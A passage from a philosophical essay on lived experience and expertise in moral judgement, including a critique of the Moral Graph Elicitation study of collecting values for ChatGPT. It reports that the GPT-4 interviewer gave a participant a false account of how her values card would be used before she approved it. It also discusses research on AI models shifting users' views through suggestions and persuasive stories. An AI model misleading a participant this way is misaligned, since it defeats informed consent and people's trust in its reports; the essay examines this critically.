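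Woollard argues that nobody can properly conclude that abortion is wrong without considering what it is like to be made to continue a pregnancy, unless they can show that the burden on the woman makes no difference. To show this, they would have to establish that the fetus has the full moral status of a person, that abortion is no different from killing an innocent threat, and that killing an innocent threat is always wrong, or wrong except to avoid certain death. Alternatively, they could argue that the woman has a special responsibility to keep the fetus alive, however great the burden on her. Woollard calls most of these premises extremely controversial. An opponent of abortion may accept them anyway, and then knowing what pregnancy is like will not change the conclusion. That knowledge would still matter when deciding how to reply to the girl, because even someone who wants her to continue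 the pregnancy should know what that would involve.

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory concerns what people learn from their position in society, and especially from being dominated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist thinkers developed it from the idea of the standpoint of the proletariat. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, reports that everyone in the debate rejects both the idea that oppressed people automatically know better and the idea that women, or the members of any other group, share a fixed nature that makes them think alike. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist has held the first idea, though critics often attribute it to them.

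Hartsock argued that the work people do shapes what they can understand, and that women and men do different work. She also used psychoanalysis to explain how people absorb these differences as children. Harding objected in 1986 that the outlook this theory attributed to women closely resembled one that other writers attributed to both African men and African women, and that early relations with a female carer therefore couldn't explain it. But she kept the theory's claim about power, and holds that researchers who start from the lives of women, especially women who are also oppressed by race and class, will produce less partial and less distorted accounts of society.

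Wylie separates a social location from a standpoint. Everyone has a social location, and it affects what they see. A hospital cleaner, for instance, may hear how doctors talk to patients when no colleague is listening. She achieves a standpoint only if she thinks critically about how her position, and the positions of others, affect what each of them believes. She might work out, perhaps with other cleaners, why managers never hear about the doctors' rudeness. Stated carefully, the argument is this:

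1. People's social positions affect what they experience, what they notice and what concepts they have for describing it.
2. People in subordinate positions often have to deal with facts that others can ignore or would prefer not to know.
3. Some of them examine how power has shaped their own beliefs and other people's.
4. So, on some questions, they understand things that better-placed people tend to miss.

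In a later paper, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie says that experience makes a difference to knowledge only contingently and on particular problems. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, add that people come to see how unfair their conditions are by working against discrimination. A survey that asks whether someone has ever considered an abortion therefore identifies at most a social location. It doesn't show whether that person has thought about the experience in the way standpoint theorists require.

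But to test for this, an organiser would have to decide what counts as having thought about it properly, which would mean defining experts in advance. In 2024 the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright raised a similar worry, that academics will credit people with a standpoint only when those people agree with academics. He proposes that a group's standpoint is whatever would win a vote among all its affected members. His proposal protects people from having their views explained away, but it gives up the distinction between what a group happens to believe and what its members would believe after reflection. Participants who judge one another's reasons might preserve that distinction, since someone who has reflected carefully can persuade them without being officially certified. This assumes that participants can recognise careful reflection when they read it.

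Lidal Dror has argued that oppression teaches less than many standpoint theorists think. Vanello (2025) summarizes and replies to this argument in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*. Dror imagines Jane, a white woman who is an expert on the American civil rights movement and knows all the facts about the oppression of Black people in the United States, but doesn't know how that oppression feels to a Black woman. He thinks Jane can still understand how racism operates, because oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, for example when they are treated unequally or their freedoms are restricted, and anyone can study that. He allows that oppressed people have an advantage in knowing when something hurts, but says that what usually matters is that it hurt and how much, not exactly how it felt.

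Dror also concludes that people who aren't oppressed have no excuse for their ignorance, since they could learn. Vanello agrees but thinks Dror overlooks part of what makes sexual harassment wrong, which is that the victim has to make sense of her life as someone to whom it happened. In Vanello's view, only people who have had to do this can gain a general understanding of the wrong from doing it. Vanello compares Holocaust survivors with historians of the Holocaust. Historians can explain how the genocide came about, but we wouldn't simply replace the survivors' testimony with theirs.

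These positions differ less than they seem to. Vanello accepts that Jane could justify beliefs about racism and recognise it in new places, and he doesn't claim that victims are better placed overall. He accepts that many people who suffer a wrong never reach the understanding he describes, and quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit's observation that survivors differ greatly in their ability to explain what happened to them. This suggests that a well-read counsellor could know most of what is relevant to the girl's question, and that some, though not all, women who have been in the girl's position could add something the counsellor would miss.

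### Speakers who are wrongly disbelieved

Experienced people can't improve a group's judgement if the group doesn't believe them. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a Black man who is telling the truth. Woollard thinks something similar happens to pregnant women, because people often trust stereotypes about pregnancy more than the women's own accounts.

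Fricker also describes people who can't explain an experience because nobody has yet developed the concept for it. Vanello recounts the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University after a scientist there repeatedly molested her. When an official asked why she had left, she did not yet have the term "sexual harassment" and said that her reasons were personal. The state refused her unemployment benefit. *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege*, an earlier paper by Fricker, argues that powerful people have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands the social world, which helps to explain why these gaps in shared concepts occur where they do.

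An organiser can reduce the first problem by not telling participants whose value they are reading. A reader who distrusts teenage mothers then can't discount a card because a teenage mother wrote it. But the reader also won't know that the author has been through the situation, which is a good reason to take the card seriously. Anonymity doesn't help someone in Wood's position, who may need a long conversation with people like herself before she has anything to put on a card. An interviewer who suggests familiar words to her too soon could make matters worse.

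### When experienced people disagree

Women who have faced an unwanted pregnancy disagree about abortion, as other people do. The two Irish groups with lived experience wanted opposite things, and the experienced participants in the 2024 study put forward 20 different values. If people learned what matters from experience, they would presumably agree more often. When two people draw contradictory conclusions from the same kind of experience, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the fact that they both had it.

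The best reply is that in much of this disagreement both sides can be right. A 16-year-old with strict parents and a 40-year-old with three children face different problems, and each may be right about what someone in her position needs. Hume also allows for differences of temperament, and says that a reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50 without being mistaken at any age. One woman may remember how much she needed accurate medical information and another how much she needed company, and a good answer to the girl could offer both. This argument doesn't help with whether a fetus has a right to life, because there the two sides do contradict each other.

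Experienced people don't have to agree with each other for others to learn from them. Suppose that 60 per cent of women who have faced the decision think a reply should begin by asking the girl what she is afraid of, but only 20 per cent of otherwise similar women think so. Even though many of the experienced women disagree, the gap is some evidence that experience taught this idea to some of those who hold it. If the figure were 60 per cent in both groups, there would be no reason to credit experience with the idea, however popular it was.

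### Adapting to bad conditions

People who live in bad conditions may come to expect little. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned not to regard their own health as something to complain about. Their experience of deprivation had made them worse judges of it, at least when they answered a simple question.

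Abortion offers examples on both sides. A woman whose family never let her make decisions may sincerely value obedience and advise the girl to do as her parents say. A woman whose partner pressed her into an abortion may have come to think that this is how such decisions happen. The philosopher Rachel Fraser told Mounk in an interview that academics who work on standpoint theory are extremely conscious of how oppression can damage people's knowledge, and that few of them hold the naïve view that oppression only improves it.

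They can reply that comfortable people adapt as well. Someone who has always had money and a supportive family may not notice how much the girl's choice depends on both, so excluding people with bad experiences wouldn't leave a panel of undistorted judges. Asking for reasons also helps. A bare vote for obedience looks the same whether it comes from wisdom or resignation, but when a woman explains why she values obedience, other people can notice that she never considered any alternative. They may also mistake a religious conviction they don't share for resignation.

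### Who speaks for the rest

In a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of an oppressed group happens to be present. Universities, newspapers and conferences select who gets into the room, and those people are usually better off than the rest of their group. Táíwò connects this with elite capture, in which a well-placed few gain control of something that should benefit everyone. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, mentions his distinction between elite and non-elite members of oppressed groups.

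Campaigning can similarly distort what the public hears about abortion. Imagine 100 women who have had one, of whom 10 bitterly regret it, 10 are very glad of it and 80 have mixed or mild feelings. If half of the women with strong feelings speak publicly and 5 per cent of the others do, the public hears from 14 women, 10 of whom have strong feelings. Listeners would get a misleading idea of the experience even if every speaker told the truth. Women who considered an abortion and then continued the pregnancy may be even harder to hear from, because many have no reason to tell anyone they considered it.

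An organiser can avoid some of this by drawing participants at random and letting them answer in private, so that nobody has to become a spokeswoman. A random sample of 500 is likely to include a few women with mild feelings who would never join a campaign. But people still choose whether to take part and how much to disclose, and an online survey misses anyone who has no time for it or speaks little English. Táíwò's criticism applies more to deferring to people than to listening to them. An unrepresentative speaker can still make a true and useful point, as long as nobody treats it as her whole group's opinion.

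### Defending one's own choice

In Paul's vampire story, all your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is wonderful. They know what it is like and you don't, so on Mill's view you should perhaps believe them. But they can't go back, and becoming vampires may have changed what they want. People who have made a serious and irreversible choice may also have a motive to think well of it, since otherwise they would have to believe they made a terrible mistake.

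The Turnaway Study, led by Diana Greene Foster at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that what people say after an experience is hard to interpret. Her team followed nearly 1,000 women who had sought abortions at American clinics. The clinics turned some of them away because their pregnancies were too advanced. Over the next five years, more than nine in ten of those who had abortions said it had been the right decision. Of those turned away, 65 per cent wished a week later that they had been able to have one, but 12 per cent did after the birth and 4 per cent after five years. Fewer than four in ten of the eligible women agreed to take part, so the figures may not hold for all such women.

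Women who had all wanted abortions thus came to accept opposite outcomes. Some may have been making the best of what happened, but a mother who loves her child has a good reason not to wish the pregnancy undone, one she didn't have when the clinic turned her away. Either way, the women's satisfaction with an outcome is poor evidence that the same outcome would be better for the girl.

Testimony can still count as evidence when it doesn't serve to defend the speaker's choice. A woman who is glad she had an abortion might say that the clinic rushed her, and a woman who is glad she continued her pregnancy might say that her pastor frightened her. If women who made opposite choices all say that they needed someone to listen before giving advice, the wish to defend a choice probably doesn't explain their agreement, because they have different choices to defend. They could still share some other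 bias, such as a dislike of being told what to do.

### Using experience without treating it as proof

A process designed to address these objections would look for people who had faced the same decision and made different choices. For the girl's question, this means women who had an abortion and women who considered one but continued the pregnancy, whether they then raised the child or placed it for adoption. Klingefjord and colleagues' proxy, having considered an abortion, is sensible here because it covers all of these women. Counting only those who had abortions as experienced would select experts partly by what they decided.

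The process would also ask people what they noticed before asking what they concluded. A woman can know better than anyone else that her mother found out from the clinic's letter, but other people can question a general claim such as "girls should always tell their mothers." People who haven't been in the situation would need enough detail to judge such claims, and Woollard's argument about memoirs suggests that a few lines on a card may be too little. They should still take part. Woollard says that people who have never been pregnant may join the debate about abortion, since people do ethics together and can correct one another.

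*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* recommends seeking evidence from oppressed people, a weaker requirement than deferring to them, but leaves open whether there are moral reasons for something closer to full deference. An organiser could record who has relevant experience, then check whether their values differ from those of similar people without it, and whether participants on both sides of the abortion debate find the experienced group's values wiser. If experienced people still disagree because their circumstances differ, the result should keep both values, each labelled with the circumstances it fits. The organiser could also ask the same participants again some months later, because a value that impressed them only on first reading may not be worth keeping.

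## Collecting values and judging which is wiser

In Moral Graph Elicitation, people describe what they pay attention to in a situation before anyone judges the answers. A chatbot running on GPT-4 first asks each participant what ChatGPT should consider when responding to the question they picked. Participants usually reply with a goal, a rule or a slogan rather than a value in Klingefjord and colleagues' sense, so the chatbot then tries to find out what they care about behind it.

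### The interview

The chatbot's instructions describe four kinds of question. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when she makes choices based on the value she seems to be describing. If she has given a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good the rule is meant to make possible. If she can't say, it can ask about a time when she lived by that value, or about somebody she admires for living by it. Suppose a participant says, in answer to the homework question, that the parent should take away the boy's computer. If the chatbot asks about a teacher she admired, she might remember that he noticed what each child was avoiding and why.

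Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policies" for the criteria a person attends to when making a choice. The idea comes from research that models a choice as a series of small decisions, each of which keeps or drops an option. On this model, someone who lists what she attended to has also listed the criteria she used to choose.

The chatbot then has to remove criteria that are merely useful. Taylor draws a similar distinction in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Nothing is wrong with him if he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream cone after lunch, but someone who stopped caring about a moral goal would seem insensitive or even perverse. The chatbot should keep only criteria that matter to the participant in this more serious way. The study's final definition of a value is a set of such criteria that people often use together in the same sort of choice.

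A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of these criteria. The list prevents some of the false agreement that Hume warned about, because people who use the same word often attend to different things. A survey that asked people whether they valued honesty would record one value, but Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can become three cards. One person attends to the limits of her evidence and to the line between fact and speculation. Another attends to how a listener might misunderstand her. A third attends to whether her words match what she feels, even when saying them is hard.

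In the trial, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. This is a good result for such a short process, and it means few people found the questions impossible. The figure doesn't measure how accurate the cards were.

### Merging similar cards

If every participant kept a separate card, the graph would contain hundreds of near-duplicates, and few people would have judged any one of them. The software therefore keeps a pool of accepted cards, which is empty at the start. When an interview produces a new card, the software converts its list into an embedding, a string of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for neighbours in the pool. A language model merges two cards only if it finds that they meet four conditions:

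1. Someone who followed either list would pay attention to exactly the same things.
2. A person who wrote one card would feel that the other fully captures what she cares about.
3. The cards are about equally detailed.
4. The people who wrote them would see any remaining difference as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise her own card joins the pool. The 500 participants produced 85 distinct values, and 95 per cent of the people the team asked felt the merged version represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues think they could raise this to 99 per cent.

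These conditions are strict and the approval rate is high, but a participant whose card matched an existing one saw the existing card first, so she may have approved it without comparing it with the one from her interview. This matters most for people with unusual experience, because a language model decides whether the differences between their card and an existing one are important enough to keep. For example, a woman who has been through an unwanted pregnancy might produce a card that differs from a common one in a single line, and that line may express what she learned from the experience.

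A further result raises doubts about how specific the cards are. Participants saw cards from the question they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones that would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2 per cent of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3 per cent of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are rather vague. If a card about describing rioters' weapons suits a frightened pregnant girl as well as a card written for her, it probably contains little that is particular to pregnancy. The software had picked the cards closest to each participant's own value, which would also have narrowed the difference. Still, much of what people learn from experience is particular, so a process for finding expert values shouldn't be designed to produce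 cards that fit everywhere.

### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, with the woman who said the girl would be committing murder. A language model had rated hers the most ideological of the opening answers to the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. The chatbot asked her to describe a time when she had made a decision based on these values. She cited the commandment against killing, and added that people in ancient times could also abort babies and that God had never made an exception for abortion.

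The chatbot tried again, and she told it about her pregnancy scare at college. She was already a Christian, but she favoured an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". The chatbot replied that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, which she had not said. When it asked what stood out in the memory, she mentioned her fear and worry. She said that she now thinks of how others would feel, and that at the time she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot asked whether these elements opened up new possibilities, and she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed.

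The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence" and directs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists situations in which those beliefs guide a user's decisions, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and feelings of loyalty and blessing. The woman hadn't mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits the fear, worry and other people's feelings that she did mention.

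This is a serious loss if the aim is to collect what people learn from experience. Her memory of being frightened at college is the part of the interview that someone without her experience would find hardest to supply. A card that used it might have directed a chatbot to notice how fear can stop a person from thinking through what will happen next. Any religious person could have produced the card she got, even one who had never feared a pregnancy.

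The woman had a different objection: she approved of the card only for Christian users. According to her Bible, other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to theirs would violate her faith. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When she said she still wasn't satisfied, it said the purpose was to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically", and asked whether the card was accurate on that basis. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card.

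The chatbot gave her a false answer. The graph is meant to guide a shared model, and the Meaning Alignment Institute states that it wants one model that works for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. Her card went into the graph with everyone else's, so a model trained on the graph could use her card to encourage a Muslim in his faith, which she had refused to endorse. GPT-4 was probably improvising a reply to an unexpected objection, and perhaps nobody meant to mislead her, but she gave her final approval after hearing a false account of what she was approving.

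The graph could have recorded her condition, because every edge has a context, a short phrase that describes when it applies. "When the user is a Christian" would have worked, and the girl in the question meets it. That context would have represented the woman's view accurately but not satisfied her, since the same model would still use other people's cards to help Muslims and Buddhists follow their religions. She believed that one religion is true and the rest are false, and a list of things to attend to has no obvious place for such a belief.

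Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it turned a slogan into something less ideological. They add that the winning value in the religious part of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with faith and the importance of conscience. Many Christians would accept this value, but it is even further from what the woman said. She thought the Bible gives the answer in almost any circumstance, and a person's conscience may disagree with the Bible.

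### Whether the interviewer leads the witness

The Meaning Alignment Institute had already warned in its design post that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by inspiring people with cards that don't represent their true position, or could even plant false values that serve whoever runs the system. The institute also worried that people who speak better English, have more education or are used to examining their own motives might get better cards. Such a bias would matter a good deal for expert values, because many people with relevant experience are not practised at describing it.

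The Meaning Alignment Institute claims that its chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on one that just sounds good. In the printed interview, the check consists mostly of asking the participant whether the card is right. The participant's approval is weak evidence that it is. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each of them that it was an individual one, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

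The trial does offer some evidence that the chatbot wasn't talking ideologically committed people out of their beliefs. A language model scored how ideological each opening answer was, and the team found no correlation between these scores and participants' later replies about whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. One might expect committed people to complain more than others if the chatbot had been changing their beliefs in this way.

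Anthropic, an AI company, reported in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) that its chatbot had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work, and about 97 per cent of them felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well. This suggests the high approval in the 2024 study wasn't a fluke. But Anthropic also relied on people's ratings of their own interviews, which don't show whether the records were accurate.

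There is some direct evidence that a model's wording can change the opinion it is supposed to help someone express. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch et al., 2025), participants wrote about contested issues with a program that suggested sentence continuations favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, the participants' own attitudes had moved towards that side. Most of them hadn't noticed the bias, and warning them about it didn't remove the effect. The interviewing chatbot has no instruction to favour a side on abortion, but it suggests words to people who are still working out what they think, and GPT-4 has habits of speech that most people don't share. Someone who approves a card about "feelings of loyalty and blessing" may partly have learned from the chatbot to describe herself that way.

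In a better test, the organisers would show each participant three cards, one from her own interview and two from people who had given similar opening answers, and ask her to pick her own. If participants chose correctly only about a third of the time, they would be doing no better than chance, even if they had warmly approved of their cards. Human readers could also list what mattered to a participant from her transcript, without seeing her card. A reader of the printed interview would probably have listed fear.

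### What "wiser" means

Participants then help decide how the values relate to one another. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser", a person considers value A wiser than value B in context C if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in C. This can happen because A makes clear what was really important about B, or because A balances B properly with other things that matter. The definition relies on her own judgement and doesn't require her to justify the change by an ultimate principle such as maximising happiness.

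Klingefjord and colleagues take the idea of clarification from Taylor, who wants to explain how reason can settle moral disputes between people who share no standard. His opening example is abortion. One side finds it obvious that a fetus is not a person, the other finds it obvious that ending its life is murder, and neither can persuade the other. Taylor thinks many people conclude from such cases that reason cannot settle them, because they expect it to refute an opponent from premises she must accept. He prefers arguments that start from something the opponent already cares about and help her see it more clearly, which he calls "ad hominem" without meaning that they insult her.

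Taylor borrows an account of how this works from Alasdair MacIntyre, who applied it to science. Followers of Aristotle and followers of Galileo disagreed even about what would count as a test of a theory of motion. Yet we can still show that physics advanced when it moved from one to the other. Applied to values, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Two outlooks may share no standard by which anyone could compare them.
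2. Someone may still be able to tell a convincing story in which a person moves from the first outlook to the second and comes to understand things better.
3. If nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which a person moves from the second to the first and understands things better, the two outlooks are not on a par.
4. So it is reasonable to regard the second as the better one.

Step 3 is essential because people who change their minds usually think they have improved. The woman in the printed interview thinks she matured when she changed her mind about abortion. Another woman might have grown up opposed to abortion and come to believe, after caring for a friend, that she had never considered what a person goes through in pregnancy. Both can give sincere and plausible accounts, but their views moved in opposite directions, so by Taylor's standard the accounts don't settle which woman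 became wiser.

Levy objects in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* that all the evidence this kind of argument produces is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. People who adopt a new outlook normally judge the change by that outlook's standards, so they tend to see it as a gain whether or not it was one. The objection is less damaging if a person can explain her gain in terms she accepted before the change. For example, a parent who wanted her son to achieve something, and found that he achieved more when she stopped shouting, can justify her new approach by her old aim.

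The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) argues that when we weigh things as different as cost, taste and healthfulness to conclude that one meal is best overall, we rely on a more comprehensive value that has these things as parts and determines how important each one is. For example, when a philosophy department compares a candidate who is original with one who is clear, it can appeal to philosophical talent, which includes both qualities. Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* argues that the values that combine morality with self-interest typically have no name, so people easily overlook them.

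A card can describe such a value and give it a title. One participant might want the reply to the girl to respect her faith, and another might want it to leave the choice to her. A card about helping her work out what her own faith means for this decision would include both concerns, and both participants might accept it.

Chang also describes cases in which someone merely decrees the balance, such as by deciding that the best evening is one part higher learning to two parts puerile humour. That settles how to spend the evening, but it doesn't reveal any deeper value that makes the proportions correct. A card could similarly pair two concerns without specifying what a chatbot should do when they conflict. Chang doesn't claim that every pair of considerations has a comprehensive value. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some disputes may have no balancing value. They leave conflicts they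 can't resolve out of the graph, which they report happened about 4 per cent of the time.

### Discipline, curiosity and family life

Many changes in what people value don't make them wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difference with three values that came up on the homework question: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moves from igniting curiosity to improving family life has shifted her focus to something else that matters, but her earlier value isn't a cruder version of the new one. Participants didn't rank either of these two values above the other.

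They ranked curiosity above discipline where motivation is the issue because both values serve a sense of achievement, and curiosity serves it more effectively. A parent who moves from discipline to curiosity would therefore better understand what she had wanted all along.

Whoever names the shared good largely decides in advance which value is wiser. If the point of discipline is achievement, curiosity may well be a better means to it. But a parent may want her son to become the kind of person who does dull things because he has promised to, and then curiosity doesn't replace discipline. The curiosity card lists moments when a person's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide someone towards his passions, but nothing about finishing a task. On this second view, the parent who moves to curiosity has changed her focus.

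### How a model writes the stories

In the trial, GPT-4 named the shared good. Klingefjord and colleagues found it hard to get people to compare values in the intended sense, since participants might vote for the value they liked more, so they had the model write transition stories. The software first groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For each pair, the model writes notes on what both values are really about, what the person now understands about the first one, and how each item on the old list looks in light of the new value. It then turns these notes into a short first-person story.

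In the story about curiosity, the narrator used to think that discipline was the key to success, and pushed himself to stick to routines until he felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy excited him so much that he spent hours reading about it without having to force himself. He realised that curiosity can lead to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

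The story is pleasant to read but gives a participant little help with the homework question. Its narrator is apparently an adult with a hobby, while the question is about a ten-year-old who has to do schoolwork and would rather be at his computer. The boy may already be following his curiosity. The story also makes discipline look worse by making the disciplined character a tired man, and it includes no one who was later glad that a parent had made him practise.

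Each participant reads three stories alongside the relevant cards. The software chooses the stories whose values are closest to the participant's own card. This helps because people judge matters they have just been thinking about, but it also means the voters on an edge aren't a cross-section of the public. Participants with religious cards, for instance, probably cast many of the votes on stories about religious values, so broad agreement about such a story may be agreement among people who already thought alike.

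In the original design, participants would instead have decided whether someone else's value was more comprehensive than their own. The stories probably made participants less defensive, because it is easier to admit that a fictional person has become wiser than to admit that one's own value was the poorer one. But the stories also made it easy to agree, because participants didn't have to concede anything about their own values.

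### When agreement becomes an edge

The October 2023 report on the trial and the 2024 paper describe the voting differently. According to the report, participants could judge that a change made the person wiser, that it made the person less wise, or that the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or they could say they were unsure. According to the paper, they could answer yes, no or not sure. The four options suit the theory better, because someone who thinks the story describes a change of focus can say so. In the paper's version, a "no" could mean either that the person became less wise or that the values were just different.

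The tests for creating an edge also differ. In the paper, an edge needs a majority of participants to agree that one value is wiser than the other in the context. The report announces three tests but describes only two. The team discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. It also discarded edges whose votes had high entropy, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If p is the share of voters who choose each option, entropy is

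H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum taken over the options. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if voters divide equally among four answers. Suppose that 11 of 20 people think a character became wiser and the other nine divide equally among the remaining options. The majority test would let this edge through, but its entropy is about 1.7, close to the maximum. If 18 people think the character became wiser and two are unsure, the entropy is about 0.5. The report gives no cut-off, but almost any sensible one would exclude the divided vote and keep the other.

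The report and the paper also give different results. The report mentions 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, two of which the team removed because participants disagreed about their direction. The finished graph in the paper has 100 edges. The team may have counted more votes or applied a looser rule, which matters because each edge received few votes. If 500 people each judge three stories, they cast 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per edge on average, so eight people could form a majority.

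### The missing reverse story

Participants overwhelmingly agreed on which way the edges should point, and Klingefjord and colleagues conclude from this that people can judge values outside their own experience. But all the voters on an edge relied on a story by the same model, so they may have agreed because they recognised a real improvement or because the story was well written. Their votes are therefore less independent than they appear, like the agreement among Goldman's experts who follow one another.

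A simple control would separate these explanations. Half the participants would read the story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half would read an equally careful story about moving from curiosity to discipline. For example, the second story could follow a woman who spends her twenties starting languages and instruments because they fascinate her, and drops each one when it becomes difficult. Then she practises the cello for 20 minutes every morning, even when she doesn't want to, and after two years she can play the music that had fascinated her, having learned that her curiosity needed discipline. If 80 per cent of readers thought she had become wiser, and 80 per cent thought the same of the astronomer, the votes would mostly reflect the stories and be hardly any evidence about the values.

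Neither the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper describes a control of this kind, although Taylor's argument requires one. When the team presented the study in the online forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one commenter's biggest question was whether the team had collected data on what happens when the process changes in sensible ways. The commenter also warned against letting AI proposals for changes to the graph become a feedback loop. GPT-4 was already proposing changes in the trial, since participants could accept or reject the stories it wrote but couldn't suggest a pair of values themselves.

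In its report, the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent system might one day propose new edges for humans to check, provided the system cannot produce moral reasoning that sounds good "for arbitrary transitions". The same condition ought to apply to GPT-4, and reversing the stories would test whether GPT-4 meets it.

Even a modest effect of good writing could fill the graph with doubtful edges. Suppose that a competent story persuades 65 per cent of readers whichever direction the edge runs. With 15 independent voters per edge and a simple majority rule, about 89 per cent of the proposed edges would pass, and the same share would have passed if the model had written stories for the opposite edges. The entropy test would remove some of them, and participants could also say no. In the report, participants seriously disagreed about the direction of only two edges in 71,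 but one would expect this result whether most of the changes were real improvements or the stories were persuasive.

### How persuasive models are

A 2025 study makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion and colleagues, compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a later model than the one in the trial, with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The advice may have deserved those ratings, but people who find a model's moral reasoning at least as good as a well-known philosopher's are likely to be swayed somewhat by its fluency, and in a transition story this favors whichever value comes last.

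In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Changing how researchers instructed a model raised its persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent, and training it further for persuasion raised it by up to 51 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, so choosing stories close to a participant's own value is probably not the main concern.

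The comparison with the trial is imperfect. Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions about policy, and found that a conversation changed people's minds more than a written message did. A transition story is a short written text, so it may have less effect. But GPT-4 was instructed to make a particular change seem wise, which is much closer to asking for persuasion than for a balanced account. Larger models were also somewhat more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, so anyone who repeats the trial with a current model has more reason to run the control.

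Deliberation depends on people changing their minds when they hear a good reason, and a story may be a good way to convey one, so persuasion isn't a fault in itself. The worry is that a model can write an equally persuasive story for a bad reason, and that a reader who has never been in the situation can't tell the difference because they have only the story to go on. Someone who has been in the situation might notice that the frightened girl in a story doesn't behave as frightened people do.

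Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. This would give readers some of the experience that the cards leave out, such as the fear in the printed interview, and it would stop the model from inventing a convenient life for each value. But the team would still have to include people who changed in opposite directions, because real stories in which everyone moves from discipline to curiosity would be as one-sided as the invented ones.

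The control would need 400 participants, fewer than the original trial recruited. The organisers could take the 20 edges that matter most to the final ranking, write a story in each direction, and collect 30 votes on each story. That comes to 1,200 votes, with each participant voting on three stories. They could also split the results by whether voters had relevant experience. If experienced women rejected a reversed story that everyone else accepted, that would be direct evidence that they could see something in the values that the others couldn't.

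## Turning judgements into a ranking

Even if every edge in a moral graph is sound, the organisers still have to decide which value a chatbot should follow. Counting how many participants chose each card ignores what they said about how the cards relate. The Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and each judged the same third value wiser than their own choice. In such a case, the third value gets neither person's vote, although it is the only one of the three they agree on.

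Klingefjord and colleagues compare the problem to recruiting for an unusual job. If everyone in the world votes for a candidate, somebody well known will probably win. The employer could instead ask everyone to name the best person they know, ask those people the same question, and keep following the referrals. An outstanding candidate whom only a few specialists know would have a good chance of being found this way, despite having almost no chance in the vote. Similarly, a value with few direct votes can win if the cards that many people chose lead to it.

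### Alice, Betty and Carla

In its design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute defends counting endorsements through a chain with an example about three participants:

1. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own.
2. Betty thinks Carla's value is wiser than hers.
3. By preferring Betty's value, Alice shows that she regards Betty as wise about this matter.
4. So Alice's vote should count for Carla's value as well as for Betty's.

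The institute adds that if Betty puts Carla's value above her own, "she ought to know". But Alice has only read Betty's card, and she may think Betty had one good idea without trusting her to judge other people's ideas.

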